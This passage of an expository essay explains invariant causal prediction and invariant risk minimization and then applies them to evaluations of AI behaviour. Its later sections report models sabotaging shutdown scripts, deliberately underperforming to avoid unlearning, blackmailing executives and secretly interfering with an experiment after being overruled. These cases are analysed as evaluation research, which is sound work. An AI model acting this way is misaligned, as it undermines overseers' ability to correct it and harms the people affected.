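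Du and colleagues identify the parents of Y by checking which variables are needed to predict the effect. If only Y is disturbed and the coefficient of every parent changes, any match that uses all the parents to predict Y must also use all of them to predict the effect. This may not hold if some coefficients stay the same. In the example, only the coefficient of X₁ changes, and predicting X₃ from X₁ alone gives an equally good match, so the method does not require X₂.

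With finite data, the procedure counts how often each variable appears in the matches it finds. The true parents appeared more often than all other variables in about 80% of the simulated data sets in which only Y was disturbed. Disturbing the predictors as well led to more false discoveries, the opposite of what one would expect with ICP. In measurements of proteins in cells, where the known parent of the protein MEK1/2 is Raf, the procedure ranked Raf first with 200 to 600 observations per environment but not with 700. The answer got worse with more data, which suggests that the assumptions hold only roughly in these cells.

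If the environments may disturb Y, the predictors and the hidden variables all at once, identifying the parents of Y is generally impossible. Bühlmann then recommends *anchor regression*, which aims only for predictions that remain reasonably accurate, so its coefficients need not be causal. When the anchors are separate environments, it minimizes the squared deviations of the errors from their environment's average, plus γ times the squared averages. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression. A larger γ protects against future shifts of the same kind as those observed, but up to √γ times as large.

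### Ranges that do not overlap

We can compare environments only at values of X_S that they share. If they share none, the set S automatically meets Peters and colleagues' general definition of invariance.

Suppose, for instance, that every country on one continent has an income of less than $5,000 per head and every country on the other has more. Once a country's income is known, its continent then adds no information. The set {income} is therefore invariant whatever the causes of fertility are, and so is every set that contains income. ICP's guarantee still holds because the true parents also pass, but its output can contain no variable other than income. A method that looks for the best-predicting invariant set has no such guarantee, because it could include any effect of fertility alongside income and the set would still pass.

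Linear regression hides the lack of overlap between environments by extrapolating. Let Y := X² + noise, with X spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one environment and between 1 and 2 in the other. The fitted slopes are 1 and 3, so a linear test rejects the true parent even though the equation for Y is the same in both. Bühlmann expects that usually no set of predictors passes when the true relation is sufficiently nonlinear, in which case ICP would identify no causes. A flexible test avoids the false rejection, but here the environments share almost no values of X at which it can compare them.

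If a predictor's ranges in two environments don't overlap, more observations from the same environments won't make them comparable. An investigator can add an environment that covers both ranges, or assume a shape for the relation between the predictor and the outcome, but then the conclusion depends on that assumption. Experiments that fix a predictor at a single value also have little overlap with the baseline. Increasing the predictor's noise instead usually leaves more values to compare.

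### Weak disturbances and small samples

A set passes when the data do not contradict its invariance. It may be invariant, or the disturbances may have been too weak or the sample too small to show that it isn't.

In the earlier chain X₁ → Y → X₂, suppose the second environment raises the variance of X₁ from 1 to only 1.1. The variance of Y then rises from 2 to 2.1, so the empty set is not invariant. But with 200 observations per environment, the fast test would accept the empty set more than nine times out of ten, and ICP would then identify no causes. An 80% chance of rejecting it would require about 18,000 observations per environment.

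A high p-value for the empty set would therefore mean little here. A confidence interval for the ratio of the true variances of Y is more informative because it shows how large a difference could have gone undetected. Even if the two sample variances were exactly equal, the 95% interval would run from about 0.76 to 1.32, and the 5% change in this example is well inside that range.

When all the assumptions hold, low power only makes ICP return fewer causes and wider confidence intervals. Peters and colleagues contrast this with conventional instrumental-variable regression, where a weak instrument can amplify bias. Low power becomes dangerous for ICP when the true parents are no longer invariant, as with the disturbed target above, because ICP then avoids false causes only if the test rejects the wrong sets.

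Many small environments cannot always replace larger ones. In a simplified setting, Mey and Castro prove that the probability of wrongly accepting a set that lacks a parent falls exponentially with the number of observations per environment. But if that number stays fixed while the number of environments grows, the probability need not fall to zero. Their test compares the smallest and largest residual variances, and the gap between these grows by chance as environments are added, even for the true parents, so the test has to tolerate larger differences.

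## When the causes must be learned from raw inputs

ICP starts from a list of candidate variables, but a photograph provides only pixels, and no single pixel causes people to label the picture "cow". The relevant variables, such as the animal's shape and the ground under it, each involve thousands of pixels. Similarly, the relevant variables in a text generally involve many words. A learner therefore has to construct the variables and find out which of them have a stable relation to the target.

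Testing subsets of the raw inputs can fail when the cause is a combination of them. Suppose that in the earlier chain X₁ → Y → X₂, the variances of X₁ and of the noise in X₂ both rise from 1 in the first environment to 4 in the second, and we observe only the mixtures U = X₁ + X₂ and V = X₁ − X₂. The slope of Y on U changes from 0.50 to 0.43, and the slope on V changes from −0.50 to −0.20. Using U and V together also fails, because they carry the same information as X₁ and X₂ together. The empty set fails because the variance of Y changes. No subset passes, so ICP returns nothing. But (U + V)/2 equals X₁, and the slope of Y on it is 1 in both environments.

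### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches for such combinations. The model has two parts. A function Φ turns the raw input into features, and a predictor w turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average error in environment e, the objective is to

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also be the best possible predictor from Φ in each environment taken separately.

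In the example, Φ = (U + V)/2 with w = 1 meets this condition. So does a feature that is always zero, which is why the objective also includes the error. Unlike ICP, IRM compares only averages, so the noise of Y may change between environments.

The problem has two levels, because each change to Φ requires finding the best w again in every environment. This is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. They treat the whole model as one function f and ask whether multiplying all its predictions by some number w would reduce the error:

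minimize Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero in an environment where no rescaling helps. For f = 0.50 U, it is zero in the first environment but not in the second, where the best multiplier is 0.86. The constant λ sets how much weight instability gets relative to accuracy.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a model using only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They also matched one label with red and the other with green, and coloured the digits so that the colour contradicted the label in 20% of the pictures in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

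| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training, which pools the two environments and minimizes the error, produced a model that relied mainly on colour, the better clue in training. That model did much worse than guessing when the colours reversed. The IRM model was less accurate in training, but with the colours reversed its accuracy was fairly close to that of the model trained without colour.

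Two environments were enough here. Arjovsky and colleagues say two are often enough, but they base this on their experiments and have no proof for nonlinear models. Colored MNIST is also an unusually easy case, because its only misleading feature is binary and visibly changes in reliability between environments.

### What the penalty can miss

The penalty checks only one number per environment, so it can be zero for a predictor that isn't invariant. Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021 that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a possible reason for IRM's failures.

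A small change to Colored MNIST produces the problem. In a simplified version, each picture has only two features, shape and colour, and both features and the label take the value +1 or −1. The two training environments keep their original colour rates, but the label agrees with the shape 90% of the time instead of 75%. The best prediction from shape alone is then ±0.8, with a mean squared error of 0.36 in every environment.

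Now consider a model whose prediction always has the sign of the shape, but a size of 0.956 when colour agrees with shape and 0.294 when it doesn't. Its error is 0.30 in the first environment and 0.24 in the second. No rescaling would improve it in either, so its penalty is zero, and the practical version of IRM prefers it to shape alone. But when the colours reverse as in the test environment, its error rises to 0.76. (Its yes-or-no answers would still follow the shape, so in this small example only its confidence goes wrong.)

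The model's penalty is zero because its errors offset each other. Where colour contradicts the label in 10% of pictures, 0.956 is slightly too low and 0.294 is too high. Where colour contradicts it in 20%, the reverse is true. The original two-level condition would detect this if w could be any function of the prediction and so correct the two values separately. Adding environments with other colour rates would not help, because the penalty is zero at every rate. With the original 25% of flipped labels and squared error, no predictor with zero penalty beats shape alone, so the success on Colored MNIST depends on a detail of its design.

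Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a non-invariant predictor could satisfy both parts of the objective, and this example shows that one can. A better penalty could fix this, but another limit applies even to the exact two-level problem.

### Why few environments are a harder limit

With measured variables, two environments can be enough to identify any number of causes, because there are only finitely many sets of variables to rule out and a wrong set passes only if effects happen to cancel. A learner that constructs its own features can choose from infinitely many combinations of inputs and adjust the weights until the changes between environments cancel. IRM's objective favours the resulting feature if it reduces the error.

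Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze this problem in a simple model. Each label is +1 or −1. The invariant features are normally distributed around an average that depends on the label in the same way in every environment. Another d_e features are spurious, and their averages and variance differ between environments. The learner sees a fixed linear mixture of all the features and has unlimited data. The paper proves that if there are at most d_e environments and their spurious averages are linearly independent, some linear features satisfy IRM's condition, use the spurious information and give a lower error than the invariant features alone. The best solution to IRM's objective therefore uses spurious information.

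Three spurious features and two environments are enough to illustrate the argument. Suppose the environments are two countries where cows and camels are equally common, and the spurious features are the greenness of the ground, the brightness of the light and the amount of sky. In the first country, greenness averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, while the averages for brightness and sky are the same for both animals. In the second country, brightness averages +2 for cows and −2 for camels, and the other two averages are the same for both. For a given animal, each spurious feature varies independently around its average, with variance 1 in the first country and 2 in the second.

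If a feature averages +m for cows and −m for camels with variance v, its best weight for predicting the animal is 2m/v. Greenness therefore has a best weight of 2 in the first country and 0 in the second, so IRM rejects it. But the sum of greenness and brightness has m = 1 and v = 2 in the first country, and m = 2 and v = 4 in the second. Its best weight is 1 in both, so IRM accepts it.

Each country corresponds to a point in three-dimensional space whose coordinates are the values of m/v for the three spurious features. The first country is at (1, 0, 0) and the second at (0, 1, 0). The weights of a combination define a direction in the same space, and the combination has the same best weight in both countries exactly when that direction is perpendicular to the line joining the two points. In three dimensions, the directions perpendicular to a line form a plane. Here, one of those directions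 is (1, 1, 0), which is greenness plus brightness.

A third country at (0, 0, 1) leaves only one direction, (1, 1, 1), which is perpendicular to the triangle formed by the three points. A fourth country outside the triangle's plane leaves none. With d_e spurious features, it takes d_e + 1 environments to eliminate every such direction.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Suppose the animal's shape averages ±1 with variance 1 in both countries. Shape alone identifies 84% of the animals. Shape combined with greenness and brightness identifies 89% in the first country and 92% in the second, so IRM selects the combination. If the spurious averages then change sign, accuracy drops to 66% in the first country and to 50%, or chance, in the second. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that if the invariant features are weak enough, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy IRM's condition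 and outperform the invariant features in training.

The paper's conclusion that d_e + 1 environments are enough for IRM seems slightly too optimistic when the variances differ. The geometry above covers only combinations of spurious features, and a mixture of spurious and invariant features can keep the same best weight across one more environment. Suppose there is one spurious feature, with average ±1 and variance 1 in the first country and average ±2 and variance 3 in the second. The mixture 4.83 × shape + 2 × spurious feature has the same best weight in both countries and predicts better than shape alone. The proof excludes such cases by assuming a condition on the variances, but that condition can never hold with exactly d_e + 1 environments. Adding one more environment rules out these mixtures, barring coincidences.

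In Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiment, this made little difference. With six spurious dimensions and up to six environments, IRM behaved like ordinary training and failed badly when the correlations reversed. With seven or more environments, it performed nearly as well as the best invariant predictor. But training was unstable, and they had to tune λ and the learning rate carefully to get these results.

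Earlier, Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee that requires even more environments. With d inputs and features of rank r (r independent combinations of the inputs), it requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. For 10,000 inputs and rank 10, that is 10,990, more environments than inputs. They call the result pessimistic. Rosenfeld's count depends instead on the number of spurious dimensions, which may be far smaller, but nobody knows that number for a collection of photographs, so an investigator with five environments can't tell whether five is enough.

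For nonlinear features, even a large number of training environments may not be enough to identify the invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the invariant features on inputs resembling the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on all other inputs. On the training data, it differs from the correct model in a fraction of cases that shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions, d_e. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and one choice of the construction's settings, that fraction is at most about one in 37 trillion, too small to detect in practice from the error or the penalty. Only training environments that roughly cover the possible conditions would rule this model out. The construction proves that such a model exists, but not that training would find it.

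### What lowers the number

Stronger assumptions can greatly reduce the number of environments needed. In the table, d_e is again the number of spurious dimensions, and all results are for linear features and unlimited data.

| Method | Environments needed | Assumption that makes this possible |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace recovery from averages | d_e + 1 | invariant features have the same average within each class everywhere |
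| The same with k classes | d_e/k, rounded up, + 1 | spurious averages of different classes move in different directions |
| Subspace recovery from variances | 2 | only the spurious features change their variance within a class, and all of them do |
| Iterative feature matching | on the order of log d_e | each environment randomly perturbs the variances and correlations of the spurious features |

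The first three come from Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. Their methods find the spurious directions, remove them, and train an ordinary classifier on the rest. One version compares the average picture of a cow in different countries. If the average cow has the same shape everywhere, any difference between two countries' averages must lie in a spurious direction. Each new country reveals at most one more such direction, so finding all of them takes d_e + 1 countries, where d_e is the number of spurious dimensions. With ten classes instead of one, each new country can reveal ten directions, so for 20 spurious dimensions, three countries would be enough instead of 21.

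The version that uses variances needs only two environments, and it works on the two in which IRM failed above. Among pictures of cows, the variance of shape is 1 in both countries, while the variances of greenness, brightness and sky rise from 1 to 2. Subtracting one country's table of variances and covariances from the other's leaves zero for shape and 1 for each spurious feature. The method also identifies greenness plus brightness as spurious, which IRM failed to do, because the variance of that sum rises from 2 to 4. Even if the learner sees only mixtures of the features, it can find the invariant part from the directions in which the difference is zero.

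This works because Wang and colleagues assume a different kind of invariance. IRM requires the label to have a stable relation to the features, whereas subspace recovery requires the features to have a stable distribution *given* the label. If the second country has a different breed of cow, the distribution of shapes among cows may change even if the relation between shape and label doesn't, and the method would then discard shape. It would also keep a spurious feature whose variance was the same in both countries. With finite data, a small change in variance is hard to distinguish from noise, so Wang and colleagues combine several pairs of environments when they have them.

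*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar assumption about the invariant features but allows the spurious ones more complicated patterns of variance and correlation. The method divides the environments into small groups. For the first group, it keeps as many dimensions as possible whose variances and covariances match across its environments, discards the rest, and then repeats this with each later group. A spurious combination may match across one group by coincidence, but it is unlikely to match across the next as well, because the groups are independent. With high probability, each round at least halves the number of spurious dimensions, so about ten rounds would eliminate 1,000 of them.

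The random perturbations do not help IRM. Chen and colleagues prove that it can still select spurious features with d_e environments or fewer. They also mention a simple algorithm that would need only a constant number of environments in their model, but they call it extremely brittle because it relies heavily on the model's details. In simulations with 32 spurious dimensions and 3 to 15 environments, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared. When they used neural networks on images, the first stage of iterative feature matching could not extract features informative about the label, so they tested only modified versions of an older matching method.

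More detailed supervision can also replace environments. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), discusses a method by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen that uses groups of examples known to share the same causal features, such as two pictures of one cow in front of different backgrounds. With d variables, the method needs about d + 1 matched examples, whereas IRM needs slightly more than d environments. But the method requires knowing which examples match, and Arjovsky points out that this is generally impossible when the causes are unknown.

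Partial invariance instead uses outside knowledge to group similar environments. Choraria and colleagues consider a target Y := X₁ + c·X₂ + noise, where c is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. IRM discards X₂ because its effect isn't stable. If we know which environments have c = 1, we can train on those alone and use X₂ as well. This gives better predictions in new environments of the same kind, but it doesn't reduce the number of environments needed to eliminate spurious features. Grouping also leaves fewer environments in each group, and without outside knowledge, the work needed to find the right grouping grows exponentially with the number of environments.

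### How well these learners work

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues built three small linear problems to see which difficulties matter in practice (*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, 2021). Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which the learner sees only mixtures of the features. The default setup has five invariant features, five spurious ones, and three environments with 10,000 observations each. At test time they shuffle the spurious features among the examples, so a model that relies on them does badly. They compared ordinary training, IRM and two other methods with an "oracle" trained on data whose spurious features were already shuffled.

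The first problem is a regression whose predictors include both causes and effects of Y. IRM came close to the oracle. Its mean squared errors in the three environments were 0.20, 11.98 and 21.27, compared with 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93 for the oracle and 1.62, 14.25 and 24.22 for ordinary training. Scrambling made no difference to IRM.

The second problem imitates the cows and camels example. The animal's features determine the label completely, so the oracle makes no errors, but they are a hundred times smaller than the background's features. IRM misclassified 42% to 50% of cases, and ordinary training misclassified 40% to 47%. A predictor needs very large weights to use such small features, which the usual training methods learn slowly.

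In the third problem, the spurious features separate the two classes by a wide margin in every environment, but in different directions. IRM's error was 48% to 49%. AND-mask, which updates the model only in directions on which most environments agree, reduced the error to 32% to 36%, but scrambling raised it to at least 45%.

Aubin and colleagues then varied the number of environments from two to ten. In the third problem, IRM approached the oracle at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, which fits Rosenfeld's result. In the second problem, ordinary training still did better than IRM. A shortage of environments is therefore only one obstacle. On the cow problem, the difficulty of learning the right feature seems to matter more.

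On more realistic data, the best-known comparison is DomainBed, a benchmark introduced in 2020 by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM. According to Choraria and colleagues, it showed that carefully tuned ordinary training often beats specialized methods, including IRM, on several benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report that subspace recovery consistently improved accuracy on the worst-served groups in real image and text data, but they applied it to the features of already trained networks. The proofs assume linear mixtures of normally distributed features, and a network's features are not guaranteed to fit that assumption.

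Arjovsky's thesis offers a reason why ordinary training may do so well. People label a photograph by what it shows, not by the country it came from. The probability that they call a given picture a cow is therefore the same in every environment, so the complete picture is already an invariant set. A large enough model with enough data would learn to ignore the grass if the training pictures included animals on different backgrounds. Arjovsky thinks models use the grass mainly because they have too little data for their size, and training then favours the simplest rule that fits. More data from the same environments can help in that case, but not in Rosenfeld's model, where the spurious features carry information that the invariant ones lack.

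This explanation doesn't cover a label that comes from somewhere else, such as a biopsy result that a model must predict from an X-ray. It also assumes that the environments overlap.

These experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly used small models, so they are weak evidence of how often today's much larger models rely on false clues. Newer theory has not removed the limit on environments for learned features. The 2026 results of Montagna and Locatello start from measured variables, so they don't apply to learned features.

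## Treating a model's behaviour as the effect to be explained

If a classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them, grass is a spurious cause of the label "cow" but a true cause of the classifier's *answer*, because replacing the grass with sand would change that answer. Asking whether a predictor uses the real causes of a label is therefore different from asking which features of a situation make a model behave as it does. Evaluators of AI models usually ask the second question. If a model ignores an order to stop, for example, they want to know whether it objected to stopping or misunderstood the order, because the two explanations imply different behaviour elsewhere.

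### Translating the terms

The table below shows how ICP's terms apply to such questions. Its examples come from tests in which a model learns, partway through a task, that its computer is about to shut down.

| Term | In an evaluation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target Y | what the model does | whether it allows the shutdown |
| Candidate causes X | features of the situation | the wording of its instructions, whether the task is finished |
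| Environment E | a scenario or a family of similar scenarios | maths problems, office email |
| Equation for Y | the model, with its weights fixed | one version of OpenAI's o3 |
| Noise of Y | randomness in how the model generates text | it resists in some runs and not in others |

The opening prompt exists before the model acts, so nothing in it can be an effect of Y. This removes the undisturbed descendants that caused trouble in the statistical examples. They can return in longer tests, where later emails and files depend on what the model has already done.

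More often, evaluators go wrong because of *aliased features*, which never vary separately within a suite. Suppose a model never misbehaves in scenario A, where nothing threatens it and its goals agree with its employer's. In scenario B, it faces replacement and has a conflicting goal, and it misbehaves in 80% of runs. The threat alone passes the invariance test because it is present in only one scenario, so the test can't compare behaviour across scenarios at the same threat level. The conflict alone passes for the same reason. ICP returns only features that appear in every passing set, so it returns neither.

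A scenario C with the threat but no conflict would separate the two. If the model misbehaved in 80% of runs there too, ICP would return the threat. If it never misbehaved there, ICP would return the conflict. If it misbehaved in 40% of runs, ICP would return both.

### What evaluators can and cannot hold fixed

Evaluators can change one sentence of a scenario and run it again, or assign features to scenarios at random. The difference in behaviour then estimates the effect of the change, without a search over sets of variables. But a writer who drafts a new scenario from scratch will also change other features, such as length, tone and characters, and any of these could explain the result.

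Evaluators also know that the equation for Y stays the same, as long as they use one version of a model with the same settings. The complete text of a prompt then fixes the probability of each response, so the complete text is always an invariant set. This is of little use because different scenarios have different texts, so evaluators describe scenarios with a short list of features, which is bound to be incomplete. If two scenarios match on every listed feature but the same model misbehaves at clearly different rates, evaluators can tell that the list is missing something that matters. A demographer could not be as sure, because the equation for fertility might have changed instead.

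Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, make unusually systematic use of this control. Working mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, they built 11 scenarios in which a model can act against people's wishes, for instance by suppressing a message. They varied 12 features independently and at random, with a few exceptions where a feature did not fit a scenario, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. The features have over seven million possible combinations, so the analysis assumes that their effects add up on a logarithmic scale:

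log-odds of misbehaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂).

Each c is the effect of one feature F. The baseline b has a separate value for every pair of model and scenario and accounts for whatever the twelve features leave out. Ordinary ICP would reject even the correct features if these baselines differed, because the scenario would still help predict Y once the features were known.

Using different models as environments is riskier. A new model, or the same model after more training, has its own equation for Y, so switching models amounts to intervening on the target. When Järviniemi and colleagues padded their scenarios with irrelevant material, Anthropic's models misbehaved more, Meta's misbehaved less and Google's hardly changed. Averaging over all the models could hide real effects in individual ones.

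### Choosing a fair comparison

Editing an input to see whether the output changes is a common way to stress-test a model. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means to pass. Let Z be something that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

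f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Often nobody can produce the edited inputs, so evaluators have to compare existing inputs instead. The right comparison depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

Suppose Y is a film review's star rating, Z is the film's genre, and the reviewer's opinion causes the text. If 80% of romantic comedy reviews are favourable but only 40% of horror reviews are, a predictor that identifies every opinion correctly and ignores genre will still give romantic comedies higher ratings on average. A fair test therefore compares its predictions across genres only among reviews with the same true rating.

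The opposite holds when Y is the number of people who found a product review helpful, because the text causes the label. Let Z be whether the review is positive. Suppose book buyers are more likely than other customers to write positive reviews and to click "helpful", but don't write any better. A predictor that uses only writing quality will give positive and negative reviews the same average score. But among reviews with the same number of votes, the positive ones will tend to be less well written, because more of them are book reviews, which get votes more easily. The number of votes is a common effect of quality and product type, so holding it fixed creates a dependence between quality and Z.

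Veitch and colleagues trained language models on Amazon reviews with a penalty for failing one comparison or the other. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. In the data where the label caused the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive. Passing even the right comparison is only a necessary condition, because a predictor can pass it and still change its answer on some edited inputs.

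Evaluators who can edit a scenario and run both versions don't need either comparison. Those who have only logs of past runs have to consider the direction of causation. A situation causes a model's behaviour, whereas a monitor that reads transcripts to detect sabotage infers a cause from its effects. To find out whether a transcript's topic biases such a monitor, evaluators should compare transcripts that all involve sabotage, or transcripts that all don't.

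### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, report that o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It might have done so to stay in operation, to finish its task, or because it was unsure which instruction took priority. The scenario could not separate these causes because the shutdown always came before the task was finished, so being switched off was aliased with failing the task.

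Readers objected that even the version with an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown was contradictory, because the model also had to complete the problems. Schlatter and colleagues then tried four clearer wordings, the strongest of which gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when instructed to allow it even with the task unfinished. Moving the instruction to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, increased resistance, even though OpenAI trains its models to give that prompt priority.

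In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), the company's interpretability team rebuilt the scenario and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Instructions about shutdown | When the shutdown comes | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|
| none | before the task is finished | 7% |
| comply with any shutdown message | before the task is finished | 84% |
| shutdown has priority, and how to comply | before the task is finished | 100% |
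| the same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | before the task is finished | 100% |
| original, without the clarification | after the task is finished | 100% |

DeepMind counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply, even an attempt to save results, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in all the other runs.

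The last row separates the aliased features, because the model still faces a shutdown but has no unfinished task. The model always complied, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. If these models resisted shutdown for its own sake, they should have resisted here too.

The other rows are harder to interpret. The clarified instructions both set a priority and explained how to comply. DeepMind had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it mistook inaction for compliance, so either change could explain the rise from 84% to 100%. DeepMind intended the warning about being wiped as a threat, but Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes it as giving the models a *reason* for the request, which might make them more willing to comply. And because compliance was already at 100%, the test would not have detected the effect of a threat that only doubled a tiny risk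 of resistance.

When Schlatter and colleagues raised the stakes by adding a line saying that the model would never run again, resistance to shutdown increased substantially in every model they tested, though they think the models probably recognized the situation as fictional. A reader of their post then rewrote the task as a points game in which, after a shutdown notice, only shutting down scored points. o3 never avoided shutdown in 100 runs with this wording, or in another 100 that included a similar line about never running again. The o3 result is more convincing because the reader had refined the wording on two other models and not on o3.

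On balance, these experiments point to unfinished tasks and unclear priorities as the main causes, although Google DeepMind acknowledges that a mild preference for self-preservation could remain. A commenter on DeepMind's post raised a better objection, that the models may work out that avoiding shutdown helps them finish the task but give explicit instructions more weight. This explanation fits every row of the table as well as ambiguity does. The two predict different behaviour only in scenarios where some other unwelcome action would help with the task and no instruction forbids it, and the suite contains none.

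In later repeats, the result varied widely between models. According to Thorstad, Palisade tested thirteen models in a follow-up paper, and an instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. The strongest wording reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%. Thorstad concludes that a single task without significant harm, and a problem largely confined to one model, are weak evidence about whether models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. In February 2026, Palisade reported a version with a robot, in which explicit instructions again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

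Unclear instructions seem to explain another apparent case of self-preservation. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, gave models an arithmetic test and a document saying that a score above 50% would lead to unlearning instead of deployment. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%, although R1 could have answered nearly everything correctly. But the materials also said the testers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, and in its written reasoning, R1 often interpreted this as a request for a low score.

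Removing that sentence and rearranging the document cut the rates to 4.2% and 0%. But the rearrangement also moved the consequences into a changelog at the bottom, so the rates may have fallen because the consequences were less noticeable. *Why did my model do that?*, a post on the same kind of investigation, calls such changes by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but warns that it can be hard to tell what a change alters.

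### Threats and conflicting goals

In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), 16 models worked as email assistants at fictional companies and could do something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive or leaking secrets to a competitor. The main candidate causes were a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goal and the company's plans. Anthropic tested each alone, both together and neither. Harmful behaviour occurred with either cause alone, but not when both were absent. With both present, the blackmail rate ranged from 96% for Claude Opus 4 to 0% for Llama 4 Maverick, and a small addition to the prompt raised Maverick's rate to 12%.

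This design separates the threat from the conflict, but it leaves other features aliased with the conflict. In most of the experiments with a conflict, the system prompt gave the model a goal, while the versions without a conflict gave it none. Having a goal at all could therefore account for part of the effect. The replacement model also had opposite goals in the versions with a conflict, whereas in the others it was just a better performer.

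Anthropic also wrote the scenarios so that harm seemed to be the only way for the model to protect its goals. Emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach. Anthropic says models preferred ethical means when they had them, so the lack of alternatives was probably a cause too, but it hardly varied across the four conditions, so they can't show how large its effect was.

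Järviniemi and colleagues varied the goal and the conflict separately. Each increased the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, according to UK AISI's summary of the work, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* Where either clearly affected a particular model in a particular scenario, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats had less consistent effects. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent parts of the story than to consequences. But the information about consequences was subtler than the several paragraphs about threats and conflicts, so the models may have overlooked it.

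Newer models do better on the original blackmail tests, and Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on them. Retraining has changed these models' equation for Y, though perhaps only for situations resembling the tests. Lynch and colleagues therefore built new scenarios. In one, an AI research assistant has objected to an experiment and been overruled. They ran 12 newer models through this scenario 20 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but each interfered openly in some runs.

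### Anecdotes and searches

The UK institute has also produced a sharp criticism of this kind of research. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to their subjects too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that AI researchers risk repeating these mistakes. In ICP's terms, one striking transcript is a single environment, so the invariance test cannot rule out any explanation of it.

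Researchers who build such scenarios answer that they are looking for early warnings. Lynch and colleagues want concrete examples of failures that developers can measure and guard against, and they advise caution about the failure rates because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures. One example is enough to refute a claim that a model never does something, but it doesn't show why the model did it or how often it would do so in ordinary use.

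Järviniemi and colleagues accept searching for scenarios that produce misbehaviour as a way to expose weak safeguards, but explain how it can mislead researchers looking for causes. Suppose a researcher tries fifty wordings of a scenario with a threat and keeps the one that produced the most misbehaviour, 12 cases in 20 runs. Luck probably raised that count. If the researcher then removes the threat and sees only 7 cases, the threat may seem to have caused the difference, but repeating the unchanged scenario might also have given 7. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues refined their scenarios on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, not just on the combination they expected to produce the most misbehaviour.

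They also estimated how much of the explained variation in behaviour came from six "strategic" features, such as threats and goal conflicts, that would matter to a model pursuing its own ends. The other six features included the date, irrelevant material and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour. They measured how much the strategic features improved the statistical fit when added first and when added last, averaged the two improvements, and divided by the improvement from all twelve features. This share was between 30% and 70% for most models, but a different choice of features would have changed it.

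In its summary, UK AISI takes this as evidence that earlier one-off cases partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper is rightly more cautious. In one scenario, the newest Claude models almost never disobeyed unless there was a goal conflict. When they did, they had often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an urgent email, as a conscientious assistant might.

### Suspecting a test

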